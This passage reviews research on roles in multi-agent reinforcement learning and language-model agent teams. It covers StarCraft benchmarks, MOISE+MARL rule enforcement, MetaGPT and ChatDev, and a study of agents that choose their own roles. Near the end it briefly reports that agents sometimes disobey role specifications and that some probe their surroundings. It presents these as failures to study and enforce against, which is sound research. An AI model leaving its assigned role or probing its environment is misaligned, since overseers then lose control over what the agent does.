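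Wang and colleagues also tested whether the roles could transfer to a new task, which ROMA's experiments had not done. They trained a team on corridor for 5 million steps, then used its policies to control larger armies without further training. Each agent still received information about only its five nearest allies and 24 nearest enemies. A larger enemy army adds new attack actions, so RODE first played briefly on the new map to find which old actions the new ones resembled, then added the new actions to the same roles as those old ones. With 18 Zealots, three times the original number, the team still won half of its battles.

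This result is impressive because the policies had never controlled so many soldiers, and it partly answers the complaint that roles made for one task are useless for the next. But the new task differed only in size. Designer-written roles such as "attack" and "retreat" would also apply unchanged to 18 Zealots, so the experiment does not show that learned roles transfer better than designed ones.

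### Roles from behaviour: ACORM and R3DM

Later researchers mostly gave up fixed action sets. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that ROMA derives a role from a single observation and that RODE's roles cannot adapt as a team changes. Their algorithm, ACORM, groups agents by their past behaviour.

A network first summarises everything an agent has seen and done in 128 numbers. At regular intervals during training, k-means sorts the agents into groups according to these summaries. Another network turns each summary into a role vector of 64 numbers, and training pulls the role vectors of agents in the same group together and pushes those of different groups apart. For each agent, the loss is:

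`L = −log [ same / (same + other) ]`

"Same" is the sum of the agent's similarities to members of its own group, and "other" is the sum of its similarities to everyone else. If both sums are 6, the loss is 0.69. If training reduces "other" to 2, the loss falls to 0.29. Training with this kind of loss is called contrastive learning. ACORM also changes QMIX's mixing network so that it can give some roles more weight than others, depending on the state of the battle.

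On MMM2, the groups changed sensibly over time. Near the start, the two Marauders formed one group and most of the Marines another. By step 12, the Marauders were attacking with five Marines, while two badly wounded Marines formed a group that stayed out of the attack. Sorting the soldiers by type would not have produced these later groups, since both included Marines.

Hu and colleagues report that ACORM did better than RODE, QMIX and five other algorithms on all the super hard maps and most of the rest. Removing either the contrastive loss or the weighting of roles made it worse, but both reduced versions still did better than QMIX. ACORM also beat QMIX and one other algorithm in three attacking situations in a football simulator. The number of groups is still set in advance, usually at three, but the choice seems to matter little. Results with two to five groups were similar, except that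 five groups did slightly worse on a map with only five agents, where every agent had to be different from all the others.

R3DM, by Goel and colleagues, builds on ACORM. It uses a two-part bonus for roles that lead to different behaviour. The first part grows when an agent's role changes how likely the agent is to take each action. The second measures how much the role helps predict the agent's next observation, by comparing a model that receives the role as input with one that doesn't. In the simplest case, if the model with the role gives the actual observation a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.3, this part of the bonus is log(0.6 / 0.3) = 0.69.

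Goel and colleagues report that R3DM's win rates are up to 20% higher than existing methods'. In a battle on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one R3DM Stalker lured three Zealots away while the rest of the team split in two to deal with the weakened enemy. The ACORM team attacked together and lost. R3DM's bonus uses predictions only one step ahead. Predicting five or ten steps ahead made results worse, probably because prediction errors add up.

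Someone must still choose the number of roles for R3DM, although anything from two to eight led to similar final results on the one map where Goel and colleagues varied it. They also set the size of the bonus and the balance between its parts separately for different maps, which ROMA's designers did not do. R3DM therefore needs someone who can run many trials on each new task, although nobody has to describe the roles.

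### Strong rivals without roles

How strongly these successes support the use of roles depends on how good the other algorithms were. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested MAPPO, which adapts a standard single-agent algorithm and has no roles. In SMAC, all the soldiers share one policy, and during training a second network uses information about the whole battlefield to estimate how well the battle is going. With the same number of training steps, MAPPO matched or beat RODE on 10 of the 14 maps.

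QMIX can also do much better than it did in the RODE experiments. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports the effects of adjusting ordinary settings such as network size and exploration time. Changing the optimizer, the procedure that updates a network's weights, raised the win rate on corridor by 100 percentage points, and exploring for longer raised it on 6h_vs_8z by 38 points.

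The table gives median win rates, in percent, on the five super hard maps. The last column comes from the work on implementation tricks. The other columns come from Yu and colleagues, who took the figures for RODE from RODE's own experiments.

| Map | RODE | MAPPO, same steps as RODE | MAPPO, up to 10 million steps | QMIX, up to 10 million steps | QMIX, tuned for each map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
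| corridor | 65.6 | 93.8 | 100 | 84.4 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 96.8 | 75.0 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 93 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 78.1 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 9.4 | 93 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 96.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 39.1 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 89.8 | 51.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 100 |

Tuned QMIX closes most of the gap with RODE and beats it on four of the five maps. But the comparison is uneven, because QMIX's settings were chosen separately for each map and RODE's were not. With the same number of steps, RODE was well ahead of MAPPO on MMM2 and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, though win rates on the second map varied greatly from run to run. The two QMIX columns also differ by more than 80 points on 6h_vs_8z, even though both research teams tuned the algorithm carefully. Differences this large between two versions of QMIX make a ranking of algorithms from separate papers unreliable.

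Roles may therefore reduce the training agents need without being necessary for winning. Some of the better evidence for roles comes from adding them to a strong algorithm and changing little else. Hu and colleagues did this with MAPPO and report a significant improvement, again largest on the super hard maps. This evidence is weaker if they did not tune plain MAPPO well. Their football results also call for caution, because QMIX is a weak baseline there. When Yu and colleagues tested both algorithms with more frequent rewards and far more training than Hu and colleagues used, QMIX scored in about 8% of attacks by three players against one defender, and MAPPO scored in 88%.

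### Winning without looking

SMAC is a poor test of whether learned roles suit uncertain environments. Each map always starts with the same units in the same positions, so a team may be able to memorise what to do.

*SMACv2* tested this by training QMIX and MAPPO teams in which each soldier knew only its own number and how many steps had passed. These open-loop policies could not react to enemies, allies or the soldier's own health. On four maps, including 2s3z, the open-loop MAPPO teams did as well as those with normal observations. On several harder maps, such as 27m_vs_30m and 8m_vs_9m, they did clearly worse but still won often. The only maps where neither algorithm found a good open-loop policy were corridor, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

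In a second test, they tried to reconstruct the team values that ordinary QMIX had learned. With only the time step as input, the error was below 10% on all but two maps.

These results weaken the case for ROMA more than the case for RODE. The blind teams could win on five of the six standard maps in the ROMA experiments, all but 5m_vs_6m. ROMA's marines change roles as their health changes, but if every battle unfolds in much the same way, they may also change roles at much the same moments. By contrast, the three maps on which RODE had its largest lead are all among the four that the blind teams could not win. RODE's best results therefore do not come from a memorised sequence of actions, at least not one that these algorithms could find. This does not prove that the three maps are especially unpredictable, because they are also the maps where winning strategies are hardest to discover,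 and a blind team might fail for that reason alone.

A fixed timetable of actions is more rigid than any role in Gaia or Prometheus, whose agents can respond to events. If a timetable can win on a SMAC map, a win with learned roles on the same map doesn't show that they adapt better than designed ones. The claim that learned roles adapt better in uncertain environments is therefore still untested on most of SMAC.

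### Different soldiers in every battle

To make memorising useless, SMACv2 draws each side's soldiers at random from three types and changes their starting positions before every battle. In some battles the two armies start on opposite sides, and in others the enemy surrounds the team. The learning team has between 5 and 20 soldiers across 15 scenarios. Soldiers have their true sight and attack ranges, which differ by type. The chances of drawing each type are the same in training and testing, so a team meets new combinations of soldiers but no new types.

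The blind teams failed on every scenario. Sighted teams trained with QMIX and MAPPO won about half of their battles against equal armies but very few when their 20 soldiers faced 23. These first experiments did not test any method that uses roles.

RODE would probably have trouble with SMACv2, because its frozen action sets depend on things that SMACv2 changes. On an old map, "attack enemy 3" always means attacking the same type of soldier, so it can belong permanently to a role for attacking Stalkers. In SMACv2, enemy 3 may be a Stalker in one battle and a Zealot in the next. Similarly, "north and east" can't serve as the role for approaching the enemy when the enemy is on all sides. RODE could still separate attacks from moves, but that is a much cruder division of labour. If this is right, RODE's learned roles have the same fault that Wang and colleagues found in designed roles: they contain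 early assumptions that later situations contradict. This remains a prediction, because neither the SMACv2 experiments nor those for R3DM include RODE.

Goel and colleagues tested R3DM and ACORM on six of the scenarios, with five runs each. Both derive roles from what an agent has observed and done, so they can give the same soldier a different role in every battle. With five soldiers on each side, R3DM did better than QMIX. It won about as often as ACORM but usually collected more reward. With ten soldiers against eleven, Goel and colleagues report that none of the algorithms made enough progress, though R3DM had somewhat higher win rates in two of the three scenarios of this size.

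So learned roles still help modestly when battles are unpredictable, but least when the team is at a disadvantage. Even this result needs a stronger comparison. The experiments left out MAPPO, which had come close to QMIX on most SMACv2 scenarios, and used what Goel and colleagues call "vanilla" QMIX, while R3DM had its bonus adjusted for individual scenarios. Given the experience with SMAC, it would be unwise to credit the whole difference to roles until someone has tuned the rival methods as carefully.

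## Organisational rules imposed on learning agents

A designer can define the roles and let the agents learn how to perform them. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) presents MOISE+MARL, a framework of this kind for multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). The framework is meant to keep trained agents to their assigned roles and to let people explain the agents' behaviour in terms of those roles.

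### Roles, missions and obligations

The designer defines the roles in MOISE+, an older model for describing an organisation of agents. The structural part of a description lists the roles and groups, and specifies which roles may communicate with or command which others, how many agents may hold each role, and which roles one agent may combine. The functional part divides the overall goal into smaller goals, to be reached in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives, and collects them into missions. The deontic part links roles to missions through permissions, which allow the holder of a role to take on a mission, and obligations, which require it, either always or for a limited time.

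One of the test environments is Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which Soulé and colleagues defined a chef, an assistant and a server. Part of a description might look like this:

```
ROLES:        chef, assistant, server              (illustration)
MISSION m1:   ingredients chopped, ingredients at the stove
OBLIGATION:   assistant → m1, at any time
PERMISSION:   chef → m1, at any time
```

The assistant has to prepare the ingredients, and the chef may help.

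According to the project page for Moise, the family of models to which MOISE+ belongs, agents reason about a description of an organisation, and a separate platform enforces it. The organisation can also change. *Using the moise+ for a cooperative framework of multi-agent system's reorganisation* describes a scheme, tested in robot soccer, in which the agents themselves decide when to reorganise, design and select a new organisation, and put it into effect. In MOISE+MARL, by contrast, each agent keeps one role throughout.

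### From a written rule to a restricted agent

A learning algorithm cannot use the word "assistant", so the designer also has to write constraint guides, of which there are three kinds:

- A role action guide takes an agent's history and latest observation and returns the actions that the role allows.
- A role reward guide subtracts a penalty when the agent does something else.
- A goal reward guide adds a bonus when the agent's history contains a sequence of events that marks a goal as reached.

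The designer cannot list every possible history and instead describes them with patterns, like those used to search text, or with a short program.

Each rule has a hardness between 0 and 1. At every step the software draws a random number. If the number is below the hardness, the agent must choose from the role's actions, and otherwise it may choose from all of them. With a hardness of 0.8, an agent is unrestricted in one step out of five. If it used half of those steps for something forbidden, it would break its role 10% of the time. With a hardness of 1, it never gets the chance. (The paper's formula has the two cases the wrong way round, but its explanation and results fit this version.)

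Missions are softer. The software multiplies the bonus for a mission's goals by

`1 / (1 − p + ε)`

where p is 0 for a permission and 1 for an obligation, and ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 0.9 for a permitted mission and 10 for an obligatory one. An obligation therefore makes a goal far more attractive, but the agent can still neglect it. This is probably unavoidable, because software can block an action but cannot make an attempt succeed.

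A role action guide, like a role in RODE, limits an agent to certain actions. But a person writes the guide's limits, and they can change with every observation.

### Reading roles from behaviour

After training, Soulé and colleagues use a second method, TEMM, to infer roles from the agents' recorded histories. It looks for the longest sequence that a group of histories has in common. If one agent waits, fetches an onion, chops it and passes it on, and another fetches an onion, chops it, waits and passes it on, TEMM would treat the shared sequence "fetch, chop, pass" as a role. To find goals, it groups the situations that successful teams pass through. A person has to adjust the grouping and remove results that look accidental.

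TEMM produces two scores. Organisational fit measures how closely the agents' behaviour matches the roles and goals inferred from that behaviour. A team with a low fit score has no clear division of labour, but it may still have followed the designer's rules. The consistency score compares the inferred organisation with the one the designer specified.

### What the rules gained and what they cost

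In each of four environments, Soulé and colleagues first trained agents without rules, using four learning algorithms, and kept the one that earned the most reward. They then used it to train new agents with a full set of roles and goals, at a hardness of 1. In three environments they also tried roles without goals.

| Environment | Reward: no rules | Reward: roles only | Reward: roles and goals | Rule violations without rules | Fit: no rules / roles only / both | Consistency |
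|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators chasing prey | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 | 12.3% | 0.43 / 0.56 / 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Overcooked-AI | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 | 7.1% | 0.48 / 0.58 / 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Warehouse | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 | 7.8% | 0.50 / 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Defending a network | 162.4 | Not reported | 188.9 | 12.2% | 0.45 / – / 0.83 | 0.76 |

With roles and goals, violations fell to zero everywhere. This follows from the hardness of 1, so it shows that the software works but not what the agents learned.

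Controlling the agents apparently did not reduce their reward. Agents with roles and goals earned between 12% and 23% more than unrestricted agents, and their rewards varied less. However, most of the increase came with the goals. Roles alone added 4%, 0.2% and 8%. Goals work by adding bonuses to the reward, and it is unclear from the paper whether the reported totals include those bonuses. If they do, a team could score higher without serving more dishes, so the safer conclusion is that the roles did not reduce reward.

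The rules may have done no harm because they required little change in behaviour. Agents that had never received the rules seldom broke them, so the roles must have been fairly close to what the agents would have learned anyway. A rule that prohibits the best strategy would do more harm. For example, if the server is not allowed to chop, the whole kitchen has to wait whenever the assistant gets stuck.

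Soulé and colleagues also point out that they may have introduced bias by writing specifications that gave agents a rule for every observation. This excludes the case that worries the learning researchers, in which the designer has failed to foresee something. They accept that the framework may struggle where roles are unclear or change over time.

Designers have to write the roles, missions and patterns and label the observations, and the paper does not report how long this took. Training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of constraints. Soulé and his co-authors later expanded the framework into a complete design method, MAMAD, which they say reduces manual design work. According to the announcement of his doctoral defence, *PhD Defence "On the Organisation of a Multi-Agent Cyberdefense System"* (LCIS, 2025), Soulé applied the approach to a drone swarm, a company's computer network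 and a set of small online services, and found it more resilient and adaptable than centralised approaches.

None of these experiments compares predefined roles with learned ones. The comparison looks feasible because CybMASDE, the software platform for MAMAD, includes ROMA among its training algorithms.

### Who answers for a failure?

Even if learned roles earned more reward, a company might prefer written ones because it has to account for what its agents do. Suppose an intruder gets past the agents defending a network. With a written specification and a log, an investigator can find out whether an agent neglected its duty to watch that part of the network or the designer failed to assign that duty. With a ROMA role vector, the investigator would first have to work out what the numbers meant. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) makes a similar case for hand-designed communication rules, arguing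 that people must be able to diagnose failures when the stakes are high.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) presents a method for tracing a failure in a multi-agent system to its source from logs alone. The method reduces the logs to entries recording an agent, an action and a state, then analyses them. This can identify the action that caused a failure, but not necessarily who was responsible for preventing it. If nobody was watching the network, for example, the logs may contain no suspicious action.

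A written role does not guarantee that an agent will follow it unless the role is enforced. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents based on language models receive the norms as text, while a separate mechanism deals with violations. Agents can report one another, and an agent removed after a report earns no further reward. MOISE+MARL also relies on enforcement, guaranteeing compliance by blocking actions. At a hardness of 0, the Overcooked agents broke the same written rules 7.1% of the time.

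In *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, Hong (2026) gave soldiers in small SMACv2 battles the roles of Strike, Vanguard and Support, and the results show that such labels may have little effect. With a simple network, the team won 48.0% of battles with the labels and 46.4% without them, a difference within the noise. Each role had its own policy in both cases, which may have made the labels redundant. With a network that weighs information about each teammate separately, the team won 79.4% with labels and 65.4% without them. However, Hong also made the soldiers share one policy in the version without labels, so removing the labels may account for only part of the drop.

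Hong expected Strike soldiers to attend mainly to Support, and they did in four of five training runs. When Hong removed one component of the network, the soldiers attended mainly to Vanguard in four of five runs, even though the designer's description of Strike had not changed. Attention is only indirect evidence of behaviour.

Blocking actions is also limited because it enforces a rule exactly as written, so an assistant may repeatedly chop the wrong vegetable without a violation. Inference from behaviour is not yet reliable enough to replace a written role. The consistency scores in the table are between 0.76 and 0.89 even though none of those agents broke a role. Some of the inconsistency may come from missions, which agents could neglect, but an auditor with only the inferred roles would still misunderstand what the designer had asked for.

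Learned behaviour can be made understandable. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng propose summaries of what trained agents do and in what order, and answers to questions such as why an agent did not act. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) train policies in the form of decision trees, which a person can read as a series of tests. These policies matched the best existing methods on standard coordination tasks and traffic signals in a fraction of the running time.

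This weakens the claim that learned roles cannot be checked, but a written duty is still needed. A decision tree for a traffic light shows when the light will turn green, but people need a standard that did not come from the same training to judge whether it should have stayed red.

### Written and learned roles on the same tasks

The most direct comparisons so far use agents whose decisions come from a large language model. In *ExRole*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) had teams of three such agents search documents to answer questions that require several facts.

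To learn roles for the MuSiQue question set, the designers recorded 64 practice episodes and described each turn with 30 numbers, such as how often the agent had searched and whether it had found evidence. A network converted these numbers into vectors that helped to predict the agent's next action, its future evidence and the team's final reward. K-means then sorted the vectors into three groups. A fixed procedure matched each group to a written instruction and to one of four job titles (Researcher, Coordinator, Verifier and Analyst). The designers therefore supplied the possible titles, and the recordings determined which roles the team used. The hand-written alternative consisted of a planner, a solver and a verifier.

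The table gives the percentage of 200 questions that each team answered exactly right:

| Roles | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 31.5 | 49.0 | 30.0 |
| Learned, but mismatched | 8.5 | 42.3 | 33.5 |
| Hand-written | 13.0 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| Random instructions | 16.5 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
| None | 20.0 | 38.0 | 33.5 |

On the first two sets, learned roles won clearly, and agents did worse with hand-written roles than with no roles. Learned roles lost on HotpotQA, where the agents had to search all of Wikipedia.

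The advantage looks much smaller in a more carefully matched experiment on MuSiQue. Liu and colleagues trained four teams under the same conditions, with or without learned roles and with or without extra credit for useful individual turns. With the extra credit, roles raised the score from 26.5 to 30.0, a difference of seven questions. Without it, they raised the score from 29.0 to 29.5, a difference of one question. The team with neither feature scored nine points higher than the team without roles in the table, so much of the original gap probably came from differences in training. Liu and colleagues trained each team only once and included none with hand-written roles, so it remains unclear whether learned roles would beat written ones under equal conditions.

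Liu and colleagues also ran the kind of test that was missing for ROMA, moving the roles between agents and changing the order in which the agents spoke. Behaviour followed the role and stayed much the same when a different agent held it. The Researcher searched in 96.6% of its turns and the Verifier in 61.3%. So a learned role can have a readable description that predicts what its holder will do, although nothing forces the holder to do it.

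In *MARFT*, Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the role descriptions from language-model agents before training them. In all six comparisons, these agents earned more reward over most of the training than agents with preset roles. One possible reason is that a general-purpose model first has to adapt to a narrow role. The gap often shrank towards the end, and the rewards were measured during training, so they are better evidence of how fast the agents learned than of how well the finished team performs.

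SERO, the system in *Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026), can change its own roles within limits set by a designer. It may add or remove a role only if five conditions still hold: the team keeps the expertise it needs, its members can exchange messages, a member can check the work, one protected role gives the final answer, and the answer has the required format. The change must also improve the score on the current task. This resembles the advice of Zambonelli and colleagues to settle an organisation's rules before its structure.

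On planning, mathematics and table-reading problems, SERO averaged 45.6 with the model GPT-4o-mini, compared with 44.1 for a system that selected from a fixed set of roles and 42.7 for one that changed its roles at random. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the averages were 66.5, 57.1 and 55.2, in the same order. Changing roles helped only when something controlled the changes, and even then not always. With a third model, Qwen3-8B, a team with a fixed structure averaged 40.5 and SERO averaged 39.8.

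## Language-model teams with assigned and self-chosen roles

A large language model can take on a role from a written description, because its training text already covers what programmers and reviewers do. This made it easy for designers to go back to writing roles in advance, now in plain English. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) and *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) each gave a team of language-model agents the jobs of a small software company. Other researchers have since let agents pick their own jobs.

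### A software company made of prompts

A MetaGPT user types a short request, such as one for a drawing program. Five agents then work on it in a fixed order. The Product Manager turns the request into a requirements document, the Architect designs the files and interfaces, the Project Manager divides the work into tasks, the Engineer writes the code, and the QA (quality assurance) Engineer tests it. Hong and colleagues copied this order from human software teams.

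A role consists of a prompt, a set of tools and a required document. The prompt is text that the model reads before it starts work, and it contains the agent's name, job title, goal and constraints. The tools differ by role, so the Product Manager can search the web and the Engineer can run code. The document has headings that the designer chose. The Architect's role might look like this:

```
ROLE:         Architect                               (illustration)
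GOAL:         design a simple and complete system
CONSTRAINT:   use standard Python libraries where possible
TOOLS:        none beyond reading and writing documents
WAITS FOR:    requirements document
PRODUCES:     approach, file list, data structures and interfaces,
              order of calls, anything unclear
```

Agents post their documents to a shared pool and subscribe to the kinds their role needs. The Architect begins when the requirements document appears and can ignore the test reports. Hong and colleagues preferred documents to conversation because information gets distorted as it passes through several chats.

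A required heading makes an agent address a point, but not necessarily well. In one sample, the request is for a colour meter "that outputs the RGB values when it moves". The Product Manager took "it" to mean the meter, while the Architect's design reads the colour under the mouse pointer. The Architect still wrote, under the heading for anything unclear, that the requirement was clear.

ChatDev's agents talk in pairs. Qian and colleagues divide the work into three phases (design, coding and testing) and split these into five subtasks. In each subtask, one agent gives instructions and the other carries them out. For example, a reviewer and a programmer continue until two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged, or for ten rounds at most. The programmer may also reverse the roles by asking for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a library, before answering.

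Each ChatDev prompt covers the subtask's aims, the agent's role and tools, the communication rules, the stopping conditions and the behaviour to avoid. Qian and colleagues found this detail necessary because agents that simply exchange messages tend to swap roles, repeat instructions or give fake replies. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven roles in ChatDev, including three chief officers, and notes that an agent's role may change between phases.

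Role prompts can be very vague. In *CodeAgent* (2024), a similar simulated company that reviews code, the chief executive's duties include being "an effective communicator with management and employees". The reviewer's prompt is more useful because it lists what the agent should look for: defects, vulnerabilities and inconsistencies.

### What the roles added

Hong and colleagues tested the MetaGPT roles by leaving some out on two programming tasks. They rated each finished program from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the corrections people had to make.

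| Roles in the team | Lines of code | Cost | Human corrections | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 83 | $0.92 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, Product Manager | 112 | $1.06 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Architect | 143 | $1.20 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Project Manager | 205 | $1.25 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | 191 | $1.39 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The full team did much better and cost about 50% more. But the comparison covers only two tasks, and removing a role also removes its document and its share of the model's computation. The lone Engineer had to code without requirements or a design. Having a single agent write all four documents in the same order would have shown whether the separate roles mattered or only the planning.

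Qian and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the roles by keeping every step and deleting only the role descriptions from the prompts. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. Their overall quality score, the product of completeness, ability to run and similarity to the request, fell from 0.395 to 0.221, the largest drop from removing any component.

The explanation given for this result makes it weaker evidence for roles. A programmer whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces built them, and without that description it wrote command-line programs. Part of the role text therefore worked as an extra requirement, which the user could have put in the request. Similarly, a reviewer described as careful about bugs found more of them. The experiment shows that these instructions mattered, but a single agent might have used them just as well.

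The two papers also disagree about which system was better. Hong and colleagues, who designed MetaGPT, chose seven tasks on which MetaGPT's programs averaged a rating of 3.75 and ChatDev's 2.25. In tests by Qian and colleagues, who designed ChatDev, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran and 41% of MetaGPT's did. The tasks and scoring differed, so both results may be correct. Neither is a good guide to today's systems, because Qian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Hong and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.

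### Teams against single agents

MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Hong and colleagues compared this with the 67% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 alone. However, their appendix shows that GPT-4 averaged 81.2% when a simple script extracted the code from its answers, which reduces MetaGPT's advantage from 19 points to 5.

ChatDev had a larger lead over GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes a program in one step. ChatDev scored 0.395 for quality against GPT-Engineer's 0.142, though it used about three times as much text and took 148 seconds instead of 16. When Qian and colleagues stopped ChatDev after the first draft of the code, it scored 0.251, so more than half of the lead came from completing, reviewing and testing the draft, which a single agent could also do.

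Later work is less enthusiastic about teams. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) write that teams' gains over single agents on popular benchmarks are often minimal. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a guide that advises developers to test a single model call, with some examples and retrieved information, before building anything more complicated.

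Fixed hand-overs can also cause mistakes. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reports that the original MetaGPT, run for comparison, put files where the Architect had planned even when the task required another location. Each role worked from the previous role's document and did not check the shared environment. The order of work kept the agents from correcting an early assumption, which is a small example of what the learning researchers complain about.

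### Back to Gaia?

MetaGPT's roles have a counterpart for most of the fields in Gaia's role schema. They differ mainly in what makes an agent comply:

| Gaia field | Counterpart in MetaGPT | What holds the agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Name and job title | Nothing; the model only reads them |
| Liveness responsibility | Goal and required document | The next agent waits for the document |
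| Safety responsibility | Constraints in the prompt | Nothing |
| Permissions | Tools | The software provides only those tools |
| Protocols | Order of hand-overs and format of documents | The software, in part |

Subscriptions look like permissions too, but they only filter what an agent receives. It can still fetch any other message from the pool.

Role prompts also differ from Gaia schemas in who interprets them. A programmer who notices a vague line in a Gaia schema decides what it should mean and writes code accordingly, but a role prompt goes directly to the agent, so the model interprets a vague line again on each run, possibly differently.

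*A Research Roadmap for Augmenting Software Engineering Processes and Software Products* (Amalfitano, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) argues that generative AI has finally made agent-based systems realistic, so research from two decades ago is worth revisiting. It gives Gaia as its example, citing its responsibilities, activities, protocols and permissions. It also suggests goal-oriented requirements with softgoals for software whose output varies from run to run. Tropos already has a notation for softgoals.

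The recommendation is sensible, but it takes up only one paragraph and does not reappear in the roadmap's final list of research challenges for autonomous agents. Amalfitano and colleagues found only six relevant papers on such agents and call this part of their analysis more speculative than the rest. They do not try Gaia on a language-model system.

The roadmap grew out of a workshop at a software engineering conference in Trondheim. One of its footnotes points to *AUTOBIZ*, a May 2025 seminar on AI-driven business processes at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. That footnote supports a remark about obligations, permissions and prohibitions, not the one about Gaia. The seminar's manifesto, *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), cites the 1999 Gaia paper and a Tropos paper. Researchers are citing the classical methods again, but these documents contain no evidence that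 the methods improve language-model teams.

Gaia's safety conditions look like the most promising part to revive, because prompts contain no equivalent that software can check. A designer could keep the MetaGPT prompts and add a condition such as "no code goes to the user before its tests pass". A short program would enforce this condition regardless of what the agents wrote to one another.

### How often agents leave their roles

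Such enforcement is more useful if agents often ignore their roles. Cemri and colleagues examined this in a broader study of failures in seven multi-agent frameworks. Experts read records of individual runs and identified 14 kinds of failure, which fall into three groups. According to the abstract of the later version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, they developed the list from 150 records and applied it to more than 1,600. A language model labelled the larger set after its labels had agreed well with those of human experts.

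One of the 14 kinds of failure is disobeying the role specification, in which an agent acts outside its role. It belongs to the group of failures in specification and system design. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 41.77% of the failures to this group, 36.94% to misalignment between agents and 21.30% to poor checking of results. The first figure covers more than broken roles, because the group also includes disobeying the task, repeating steps and losing track of the conversation. The percentages also depend on the version of the study, according to *Maat* (2026).

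*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same list of failures and reports rates for its own agents of 1.5% for disobeying the role and 11.8% for disobeying the task. These rates are therefore indirect evidence about the seven frameworks.

If the rates are typical, agents violate their task instructions about eight times as often as their role instructions. That would reassure designers who rely on role prompts, but a role can also be too vague to violate. It is hard to see how the chief executive in CodeAgent could violate its job description, for example. In Gaia's terms, an evaluator can record a violation only where the designer wrote down a duty or a limit.

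The result may not apply to teams that use newer models or are more loosely connected. Cemri and colleagues examined models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are several generations old. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the systems they studied also shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps its information private, other failures appear. For example, some agents probe their surroundings, which the paper classifies as a sharper form of disobeying a role. Maat includes a software check on declared role boundaries, though its public testing of that check is still limited.

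### Agents that choose in turn

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, argues that a designer may not need to assign occupations to agents that already know so many. The argument is based on an experiment with eight language models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The paper reports more than 25,000 runs across 20,810 configurations, while its table of experiments adds up to 20,810 tasks.

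The tasks were artificial and had four levels of difficulty. An easy one was a security review of a programming interface. A multi-phase task was to plan a company's move to a stricter security system. The hardest tasks involved conflicts, for instance between a chief executive, the lawyers and the head of finance. A separate language model scored each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum of these four scores divided by 16.

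Dochkina tested eight ways of coordinating a team and reports four in detail. The last column of this table comes from a pilot with eight copies of GPT-4.1-mini on the two harder levels.

| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent knows when it starts | Model calls for N agents | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | The coordinator's plan | N + 1 | 0.640 |
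| Sequential | Each agent, in a fixed order | The finished work of all earlier agents | N | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after all have announced their intentions | The others' intentions | 2N | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents at once | Which roles agents took in earlier tasks | N | 0.503 |

Complete freedom was the worst arrangement, because agents that chose at the same time duplicated one another's roles. The sequential protocol avoids this by having each agent choose after seeing the earlier choices, as teams do in a sports draft. An agent with nothing to add may sit out the task.

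The main comparison used 16 agents on multi-phase tasks, with 120 tasks per model:

| Model | Sequential | Coordinator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 | +14.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 | +12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 | +12.2% |

The difference is about 1.7 points out of 16 for Sonnet and is statistically significant for all three models. Dochkina concludes that developers should give agents a mission, a protocol and a capable model but no roles, and calls fixed roles an "anti-pattern".

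### Freedom or information?

In both teams, agents invented the roles at run time. In one team, a coordinator that was itself a language-model agent read each task and made up roles for its teammates, while in the other each agent chose its own. The comparison therefore does not test roles that a designer wrote.

The sequential and coordinator-led teams also differed in what the agents could see. If the second agent's plan overlooks a legal deadline, the third agent in the sequential team can read the plan and correct it. Under the coordinator, all the workers start together, so none of them sees the mistake. Dochkina herself attributes the sequential team's success to its access to finished work, which is a good explanation but has little to do with who picks the roles.

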